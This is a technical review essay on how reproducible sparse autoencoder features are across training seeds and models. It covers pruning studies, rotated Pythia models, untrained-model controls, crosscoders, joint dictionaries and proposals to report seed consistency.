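Pruning sets some of a language model's weights to zero so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used SAEs to study how this affects a model's features. It compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also uses the typical size of each weight's inputs to choose which weights to remove.

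They trained TopK SAEs on the original and pruned models. Two latents counted as matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows some of the results, along with each model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

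| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 64 | 822 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, magnitude | 64 | 333 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 64 | 34,020 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 410 | 489 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 410 | 2,359 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, Wanda | 18 | 53 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, magnitude | 18 | 2,583 | 51% |

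Under the same rule, the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds averaged only 2.8% and did not exceed 3.9% for any model, pruned or unpruned.

A pruned copy can't have more in common with the original model than the original has with itself, so with independent SAE seeds, the match rate between the two models should be no higher than roughly the same-model baseline of 2.8%. A rate far above that baseline suggests that the SAEs shared something the baseline SAEs did not. Borobia and colleagues instead treat the baseline as a floor and conclude that rates 18 to 29 times higher reflect genuine effects of pruning.

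The SAE seed is the most likely candidate. The paper gives seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between conditions. This suggests that the original and pruned models' SAEs both used seed 0, though the paper does not state the seed for the pruned models' SAEs.

The results for individual latents fit this explanation. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76% of the latents in the rarest-firing fifth had a match, compared with 15% in the most frequent fifth. After 50% Wanda pruning, the figures were 65% and 0.6%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features survive because they rely on specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt. If so, rare latents should also be easy to find again when an SAE is trained on the original model with a new seed, but in other studies they were the hardest to find. A shared start would make rare latents match more often, because they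 move least during training.

It could also explain why so many latents survive in models that have almost stopped working. Magnitude pruning raised Llama's perplexity from 18 to 2,583, but half of the model's latents still had a match. In Gemma 3, the copy with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda predicted text worse than the magnitude-pruned copy, but more of its latents matched.

Each SAE was trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeated dozens of times, which makes it more plausible that the SAEs kept traces of their initialization. The 2.8% baseline is also unsurprising with so little data, given how few matches Ghosh and colleagues found after brief training.

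Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving latents matter more to the model's output. They removed single latents and measured the change in next-token probabilities, which was almost the same for latents with the best and worst matches (0.695 and 0.696 in the original Gemma 3). We may learn little about either group from this result, because the test apparently compares the model's normal output with its output after an SAE reconstruction minus one latent. The SAE on Gemma 3 leaves about 37% of the variance unexplained, and this error is present whichever latent is removed.

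Another experiment in the study avoids the seed problem by using the same SAE before and after pruning. Borobia and colleagues applied published SAEs, trained on the unpruned models, to the pruned models' activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of unexplained variance rose from 26.7% to 28.3% after 30% Wanda pruning and to 36.9% after magnitude pruning. This is better evidence that Wanda leaves more of the original activation structure intact than magnitude pruning does, but it doesn't show how many individual features survive.

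### Matching directions in rotated models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann studies nine Pythia-70M models that differ only in their model seed and reports two findings that are hard to reconcile. The models' activations differ by a rotation that looks completely random, yet SAEs trained separately on these models have almost the same decoder directions. At intermediate layers, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another model's SAE was 0.91 to 0.93.

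If a rotation $R$ turns model A's activations into model B's, a feature with direction $\mathbf{v}$ in model A should have direction $R\mathbf{v}$ in model B, as in the earlier example of a rotated copy. For a randomly chosen $\mathbf{v}$, the expected cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and $R\mathbf{v}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$ divided by the number of dimensions, which is 0.0006 based on McCann's measurements. Choosing the nearest of 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would give a cosine of only about 0.18, so the reported cosines are roughly five times as high as expected.

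McCann explains the conflict by proposing that the decoders line up while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But an SAE's decoder reconstructs the activations in their own coordinates, and training penalises any difference between the reconstruction and the activations. If model B's activations are rotated, a decoder that has learned their features must be rotated too.

The conflict would be resolved if the SAEs started from the same initialization, but this is an inference, because neither the paper nor McCann's post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal*, gives the SAE seeds. The SAEs were trained on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, while most studies of SAE seeds use hundreds of millions or billions. By the formula for twins, a cosine of 0.92 requires each direction to finish within about 16 degrees of its start, which is plausible with so little data.

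Another result in the paper suggests that its SAEs may not have learned much specific to the models. On a small transformer trained to track nested brackets, McCann fed the SAEs random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they still explained 94–98% of the noise's variance at the internal layers. An SAE that reconstructs such noise this well could also reconstruct the real activations without having found the model's features.

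A large average activation is a less convincing explanation for the shared features. It can make directions within one model look alike, but if the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their average activations should point in different directions too.

The paper has no same-model baseline, though one could have revealed the problem. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on one Pythia model should agree at least as well as SAEs trained on different models. If, after the same training, they scored well below the cross-model score of 0.92, that score couldn't reflect shared features. An even quicker check would be to count the matched pairs in which both latents have the same index.

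McCann presents the high decoder cosines as a reproduction of the standard evidence for universality, and cites Lan and colleagues as an example of that evidence. But Lan and colleagues pair latents by activation correlation, so doubts about McCann's decoder cosines don't apply to their results.

McCann estimated the rotation from the models' activations, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the SAE seeds. McCann also ran one model's SAE on the other models and checked whether each latent fired on the same tokens. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before McCann rotated the other models' activations into the first model's coordinates, and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Depending on the layer, 15–51% of latents reached a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. This is reasonable evidence that the models share some features, but it is much weaker than near-identical decoder directions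 would suggest.

### What untrained models can rule out

Even with independent seeds, SAEs on different models can agree for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. A transformer with random weights still turns each token into a particular vector and carries information about the token through its layers. SAEs on two such models could both have a latent that fires only on the percent sign. The two latents' activations would correlate almost perfectly, although neither model has learned anything.

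Wang and colleagues found that the highest correlations between trained models mostly come from simple latents. Both models do contain these features, but the text and the tokenizer alone may be enough to produce them.

Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers and still obtained plausible automatic explanations of the latents. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't show that the language model learned the feature during training, since it may only describe a regularity in the input that random weights preserve.

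Heap and colleagues' result is about how interpretable the latents look, not how often they match. A control for universality would train SAEs with independent seeds on two untrained models with different random weights, then match their latents using the same text, measure and filters as for the trained models. If the trained models matched at 40% and the untrained ones at 30%, much of the trained models' agreement could come from the input. If the untrained models matched at only 2%, the input alone would be a poor explanation.

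Looking at which latents match is more informative than subtracting the match rate for untrained models from the rate for trained models, because training may replace many token-level features with others. For example, a latent for expressions of purpose that appears only in the trained models is much better evidence of shared learning than a latent for a single punctuation mark that appears in both trained and untrained models, which is weak evidence.

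As a control within one model, we can train many SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, each with its own seed, and count the latents that reappear in nearly all of them. If few do, the SAE design and the text statistics can't by themselves account for the large stable group in the trained GPT-2. If many do, stability across seeds is not a sign that the language model learned the feature. Either result would be better evidence about learning than plausible explanations of the latents.

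Comparing untrained models can show the effect of SAEs starting from the same initialization only if the SAEs trained on those models use different seeds. If both untrained models' SAEs started from the same directions, their decoder cosines could be high for the same reason as in the trained models.

### Independent seeds in both comparisons

Different SAE seeds make two models look less alike than they are, while a shared seed can make them look more alike. Using independent seeds in both the cross-model comparison and the same-model baseline solves this problem.

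| SAEs on different models | SAEs on the same model | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent starts | Independent starts | None from the starting weights |
| Shared start | Independent starts | The models look too similar |
| Independent starts | Shared start | The models look too different |
| Shared start | Shared start | The baseline is too high to be useful |

Using one seed everywhere would not cancel out the effect. Two SAEs trained on the same model with the same seed and data order are the same SAE, apart from small numerical differences, so the baseline would be close to 100%. Changing the data order would lower the baseline, but it would still be a poor estimate of how often independent SAEs match. In the comparison of attribution graphs described earlier, SAEs with the same initialization but a different data order still matched more often than SAEs with different initializations.

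Researchers can easily give several SAEs the same seed by accident. An example configuration in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the SAELens library, sets the seed to 42. Anyone who copies the settings for each new model will probably reuse that seed for every SAE. If the activation vectors and dictionaries also have the same size, the SAEs may begin with identical directions.

When the seeds of published SAEs are unknown, researchers can check for a shared initialization by comparing latents with the same index before any matching. If the SAEs were initialized independently, the average cosine similarity of these pairs should be close to zero. Latents that never fire are especially useful for this check because they may have barely moved from their initial values. If the SAEs share an initialization, shuffling the latents won't help, because matching will pair the same latents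 again. At least one of the SAEs needs to be retrained with a new seed.

Researchers who train their own SAEs can measure the effect of a shared seed. Suppose they train SAEs with seeds 1, 2 and 3 on each of two models. Three of the nine cross-model pairs share a seed. If those three match at 60% and the other six at 35%, the shared seed adds about 25 percentage points, and only the 35% is comparable with the baseline. If both groups match equally well, there is no sign that the starting weights still affect the result.

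## Can joint training or more stable dictionaries replace the baseline?

A baseline from independently seeded SAEs is fair but may still be low. If two SAEs on one model share only 30% of their latents, comparing them with an SAE on another model reveals little about the other 70%. Researchers have tried to address this by training SAEs that agree more often, training one dictionary on several models at once, and comparing quantities that vary less across seeds than single latents do. Each approach can help, but a cross-model study still needs repeated training runs.

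### SAEs that agree more often

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tie each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of latent directions, $\mathbf{h} = \sum_j z_j\mathbf{v}_j$. Ignoring biases, encoder row $i$ then gives

$$\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} = z_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j).$$

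Aligned training fixes $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ at 1, so each latent responds to its own contribution at the right strength. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near zero for many latents, and these latents also tend to match poorly with those in other SAEs. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the constraint improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, decoder similarity between seeds was also higher throughout training.

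Part of that gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which lower the average similarity. The constraint also can't determine which rotation of the axes an SAE learns. Latents pointing north, east, south and west satisfy it, and so do latents pointing along the diagonals.

Weight regularisation penalises the squared size of an SAE's weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied it to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the share of live latents that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents collapsed. At $k = 40$, 1,699 of 16,384 were still alive, and 35% of these is about 600. If the original share was just under 2%, the number of shared latents had been about 330, so it less than doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unregularised SAE with about 1,500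 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the result even depended on the measure. With the same penalty, the share of all latents passing the strict rule rose from 1.7% to 12.5%, while the share with a decoder match above 0.7 fell from 48% to 43%.

Ordered SAEs try to make each latent's position in the dictionary meaningful. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct each activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on:

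$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\Big\lVert \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i\leq\ell} z_i\mathbf{v}_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ latents. Early latents appear in more of these sums, so common features should come first. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the order was much more consistent across seeds than in Matryoshka SAEs, which use only a few cut-off points. Roughly the first thousand latents also had more similar directions. Over the whole dictionary, however, the ordered SAEs agreed less than the Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed slightly less well.

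Ordered SAEs are especially sensitive to sharing the same initial weights. On Pythia-70M, two that started from the same weights reached an average matched cosine of 0.8 despite training on different datasets. Wang, Quach and colleagues suspect that latents later in the ordering hardly changed during training, because they receive smaller updates.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. For each activation vector, their method, ConSDL, searches for the sparse code that suits the current dictionary best:

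$$\mathbf{z} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}\geq 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert \mathbf{h} - W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1.$$

It then refits the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, which would make them too small. It updates the dictionary only after this refit. Another term discourages latents that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

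Across 36 configurations on two language models and two vision models, matched latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 between seeds and an average activation correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18% and 36% above the average of six existing SAE types, but only 2% and 13% above the best existing type on each measure. The gain in activation correlation is more useful here because cross-model studies usually match latents by activation correlation. Reconstruction stayed about the same. Training takes more computation because the method requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation vector. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

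Researchers can also combine several runs of an ordinary SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many independently seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappears. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents and trained it briefly. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one, while an SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. Further training made some latents in the stable pool less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions are still useful for reconstruction.

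Pooling depends on a same-model baseline, because the reappearance rates come from comparing many seeds. It also needs new runs, because latents chosen for their high rates will tend to score somewhat lower on seeds that weren't used to choose them, and because two dictionaries built from the same pool are not independent.

### When the constraint produces the agreement

A method can make SAEs agree without making them more accurate. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder are an obvious example. The problem is milder in realistic methods, but Choi and colleagues still found it when they removed parts of theirs. Each dictionary in this table has 12,288 latents, and usable latents are those that are neither dead nor duplicates.

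| Model | Version of ConSDL | Matched cosine between seeds | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 25% |
| CLIP | With refitting | 0.85 | 55% |
| CLIP | With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 100% |
| CLIP | With refitting and similarity penalty | 0.78 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M | Sparse coding only | 0.29 | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting | 0.84 | 74% |
| Pythia-160M | With similarity penalty | 0.30 | 28% |
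| Pythia-160M | With refitting and similarity penalty | 0.81 | 100% |

On CLIP, the two versions with the similarity penalty agreed less across seeds than the two without it, but both versions without it had thousands of duplicates. If both runs contain many copies of one common direction, each copy has a good match in the other run and raises the average agreement. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates from the version with refitting alone, its agreement fell.

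Their synthetic experiments give some reason to treat agreement between seeds as a sign of correct recovery. Across many combinations of method and dataset, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and agreement in activations correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. But the data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions. If a model represents some concepts as curves or as planes with no preferred axes, a method can reach high agreement by always choosing the same arbitrary description. Wang, Quach and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for ordered SAEs, where a badly chosen order could suppress other, equally valid dictionaries.

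An arbitrary but consistent choice of axes can even create a false difference between models. Suppose models A and B both spread part of their activations almost evenly over the same four-dimensional region, with a slight excess along one set of axes in A and along another in B. Ordinary SAEs would learn more or less random axes, so the same-model and cross-model match rates would both be low. A very consistent SAE would learn the slightly favored axes in every run, one set on A and the other on B. The same-model match rate would then be 100% and the cross-model rate could be zero, although the models are nearly identical.

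Researchers using more reproducible SAEs therefore still need to measure a same-model baseline on both models, with the new SAE type and the same matching rule. When a latent is missing from the other dictionary, they also need to check whether a small group of latents there carries the same information.

### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids matching altogether. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this type of joint dictionary in 2024, and researchers mostly use it to find out what fine-tuning changes in a model. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single activation $z_i$ for each latent. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

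$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^A = \sum_i z_i\mathbf{v}_i^A + \mathbf{b}^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^B = \sum_i z_i\mathbf{v}_i^B + \mathbf{b}^B.$$

The original training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{h}^A - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{h}^B - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^B\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i\big(\lVert\mathbf{v}_i^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{v}_i^B\rVert\big).$$

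The decoder vectors can have any length here, and their lengths indicate which model uses a latent. If $\mathbf{v}_i^A$ is close to zero and $\mathbf{v}_i^B$ is not, researchers classify latent $i$ as specific to model B. If the lengths are similar, they classify it as shared.

This setup can make a feature look shared when only one model has it. Suppose model A represents US Supreme Court citations separately from other legal citations, while model B represents only legal citations in general. A latent that reads model A's activations could fire only on Supreme Court citations. Whenever it fires, model B's activations contain the general citation feature, so a decoder direction for that feature can reduce the error on model B. The latent would then have substantial decoder directions in both models, although model B doesn't represent the distinction. The activation $z_i$ doesn't reveal this,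 because both models share that single value by design.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

The opposite mistake is better documented. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat-tuned version and identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model.

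In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a feature's direction from the model where the feature is weaker. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length $s$ to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs a vector of length $c$ in the same direction. The loss for that model is $(s-c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is lowest at

$$c = \max(0,\ s - \alpha/2).$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, a feature of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8. The same feature with length 0.2 in the base model shrinks to zero, so the latent looks specific to the chat model.

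In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. One shared latent adds $\alpha z(\lVert\mathbf{v}^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{v}^B\rVert)$ to the sparsity penalty. Two separate latents that fire on the same inputs add $\alpha z\lVert\mathbf{v}^A\rVert$ and $\alpha z\lVert\mathbf{v}^B\rVert$, which sum to the same amount. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

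Minder and colleagues test for both problems by checking how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_i(x)\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports the chat-only label, while a ratio near one means the feature is about equally present in both models. Applying the same test to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, because the feature is still in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling, because other latents have captured the feature there.

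The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most failed these tests. Some had exactly the same direction as a base-only latent (a cosine of 1). This form of the test relies on the base and chat models having similar coordinates, so it would not work directly on two separately initialised models.

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK nearly eliminated both problems. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction, and because it limits how many latents can be active, two separate latents take up two places where one shared latent would take up one. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the joint loss to several models and uses BatchTopK partly for this reason. This choice may make the features less reproducible, though, since ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 had far more unstable latents than those with an L1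 penalty.

### Training different models to use the same latents

Other joint dictionaries give each model its own encoder. *Universal SAEs*, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, choose one model at random to encode each batch and train the decoders of all the models to reconstruct from that code. SharedSAE, the joint dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four language models, uses a loss of the form

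$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(\mathbf{h}_m, \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m) + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(\mathbf{h}_{m'}, \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{m\to m'}),$$

plus a small term to keep latents from dying. $N$ is the number of models, $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{m\to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from the latents of model $m$. The second sum is low only if latent $i$ carries similar information in every model.

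During half of training, SharedSAE selects the active latents using all the models together. During the other half, it uses one random model to select the latents for all of them, so that the dictionary can later run on one model alone. On a single model, SharedSAE explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs and 76% for a universal SAE. With joint selection, one model's latents also explained 75% of the variance in another model's activations.

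The shared latents correlated across models about 1.8 times as strongly as matched latents from separate SAEs. The median for separate SAEs was 0.45, which implies about 0.81 for the shared latents. Two SAEs trained separately on Qwen3 reached only 0.77, so agreement above that same-model level must come partly from joint training.

Ognev and colleagues recognise part of this problem. When the models choose latents together, the same latents fire in all of them by construction. They therefore also compared the models with each one choosing alone. SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary, had the highest correlation under joint selection, but SharedSAE overtook it when the models chose separately. Even in that test, training has already pushed the encoders towards agreement. The test can show that information about a latent is available in each model, but not that an SAE trained on that model alone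 would have found it.

The loss can also affect how many latents count as shared. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* gives each model private latents in addition to the shared ones. Its loss rewards shared latents for firing on the same tokens at similar strengths, and training also has to keep the private latents from absorbing everything. The balance between shared and private latents therefore depends partly on how the loss weights these two goals, and researchers would need to vary those weights before treating the balance as a fact about the models.

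For models that differ only in their seed, a simpler option is to rotate one model's activations into the other's coordinates, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does, and then train an ordinary SAE on both sets of activations. The resulting dictionary would still depend on the SAE's own seed.

### Does a joint dictionary depend on its seed?

Researchers have studied seed variability much less in joint dictionaries than in ordinary SAEs. They have mainly compared joint dictionaries on reconstruction, how evenly the models use each latent, and how well descriptions transfer between models. Minder and colleagues found similar sparsity artefacts in L1 crosscoders that another group had trained independently, but this doesn't show that the same latents recur.

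Crosscoders likely vary somewhat from seed to seed, because a crosscoder is mathematically an SAE. Joining $\mathbf{h}^A$ and $\mathbf{h}^B$ end to end gives one activation vector, and joining $\mathbf{v}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{v}_i^B$ gives one decoder direction. The loss is then that of an SAE on the combined vector, with a slightly different penalty. Rare features, splitting and arbitrary axes can therefore cause disagreement between crosscoders too. Training on two models at once might reduce it if a choice that is arbitrary in one model is well determined in the other, but only repeated training can show whether it does.

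A study could train several crosscoders on the same two models with independent seeds and match their latents using the combined directions. It could then report how often each latent reappears and how often it keeps its label as shared or model-specific. A latent labeled as specific to one model in one run and as shared in another is poor evidence of a difference between the models, even if its meaning is clear.

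It would also help to train a crosscoder on a model's activations and a rotated, rescaled copy of them. The copy contains the same features, so every model-specific latent would be a false positive. Reducing the copy's scale would show how easily the method misclassifies weak features as missing. For methods that train separate encoders to agree, pairing a trained model with an untrained one would be a useful test, since any latents they share can't come from something both models learned.

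Joint training removes the need to match latents between models, so it avoids matching errors. It still requires repeated runs and a control in which the correct answer is known.

### Comparing something steadier than single latents

Other researchers accept that individual latents vary and look for something that doesn't. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, they trained networks with three seeds, then trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network. Each SAE had 512 latents for a 128-dimensional layer.

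After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine between SAE seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, and 1–2% of latents matched above 0.7. Chance similarity is high in so few dimensions, and the earlier formula slightly overestimates it at about $\sqrt{2\ln 512/128} = 0.31$ for the best match between random directions. The dictionaries therefore agreed little more than unrelated ones would.

Patil and colleagues argue that the causal effects of the latents are nevertheless stable. They remove a latent's contribution from the network and measure the share of the solution's space and time that contains 80% of the resulting change. A small share means the effect is concentrated in one region. The average share ranged from 17% to 48% across the six equations and was lower than for principal component analysis in every case.

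The experiment doesn't show that causal effects stay stable when the SAE changes, because the paper claims stability across seeds of the physics networks, while the low cosines are across seeds of the SAEs. The paper reports a standard deviation across network seeds below 0.05 for four equations, but the table it cites gives values from 0.11 to 0.33. Those larger values also include differences between physical quantities, so they neither support nor disprove the claim.

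The measure itself may also be stable for an uninteresting reason. The layer feeds directly into a linear output, so removing latent $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{v}_k).$$

The second factor is the same everywhere, so how concentrated the effect is depends only on where the latent fires. SAE training makes latents fire in limited regions whatever they represent, so any two SAEs with similar sparsity could get similar scores. In line with this, when Patil and colleagues compared their chosen latents with others of similar average activation, the others had more concentrated effects in four of the six equations.

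A summary of causal effects can be stable even when the individual effects vary. In Li's ablation tests on vision encoders, many matched latents had different effects on the output. Researchers could run a similar test on two language models with the same tokenizer by comparing how removing a latent changes the next-token probabilities. The models wouldn't need to share coordinates, but the same-model baseline would probably be low.

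Groups of latents are more promising. Choi and colleagues clustered the decoder directions of their SAEs on CLIP and compared the cluster centres across seeds. They divided the similarity between seeds by the similarity between two clusterings of the same dictionary, to correct for instability in the clustering itself. The resulting score was 1 for clusters of about 192 latents and fell to 0.88 for clusters of about three. Coarser comparisons are thus more reproducible but less informative, since two models could have the same broad groups and differ in many of the features within them.

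The subspaces that unstable latents occupy are similarly reproducible across seeds. Lan and colleagues describe a weak form of universality in which whole dictionaries are similar but don't contain the same individual latents. Each of these measures still needs its own baseline between seeds on the same model and its own chance level, which is high for large subspaces.

### Should every SAE study report its consistency?

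Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between seeds as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE is repeatable, and other researchers often build on published SAEs and their explanations. Researchers who remove, steer or trace particular features also assume that those features didn't arise by chance in one run. For new SAE designs and published collections, Song and colleagues recommend training two or three SAEs and reporting the average PW-MCC. They accept that in a one-off application the computing budget may be better used elsewhere, but think researchers should then list the lack of a PW-MCC score as a limitation.

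They also show that consistency is related to meaning. For matched latents with a cosine above 0.58, a language model rated the similarity of their explanations at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control on an untrained GPT-2, with the same SAE settings, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, although the latents could still score well on automatic explanations. The large stable group in the trained GPT-2 is therefore not just a product of the SAE design and the text, and stability measures something that automatic explanation scores do not.

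The main reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. A latent that reliably detects false statements would be useful even if no other SAE contained it. Paulo and Belrose point out that a single run probably misses interpretable features that other runs find. Critics also worry that focusing on stability could discourage exploratory work or distract from larger structures such as circuits, groups of connected features that carry out a task.

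Song and colleagues answer that exploration can begin with one run, but that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability. They add that a circuit is hard to verify if its components change from run to run. They also warn that their own proposal could lead researchers to favour consistent features and overlook rare ones, such as features for minority groups or less common languages.

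Whether a comparison between models depends on reproducible latents varies with the claim. A researcher who finds a useful latent in one model can test it directly, and it doesn't need to be unique. But claiming that another model lacks the feature assumes that the second SAE would have found it if it were there, which is an assumption about reproducibility. PW-MCC doesn't fully support that assumption, because it averages over the whole dictionary and compares directions within one model. Supporting it requires measuring how often that particular latent reappears across runs, using the same matching rule as between the models, and two or three runs are too few to estimate that rate well.
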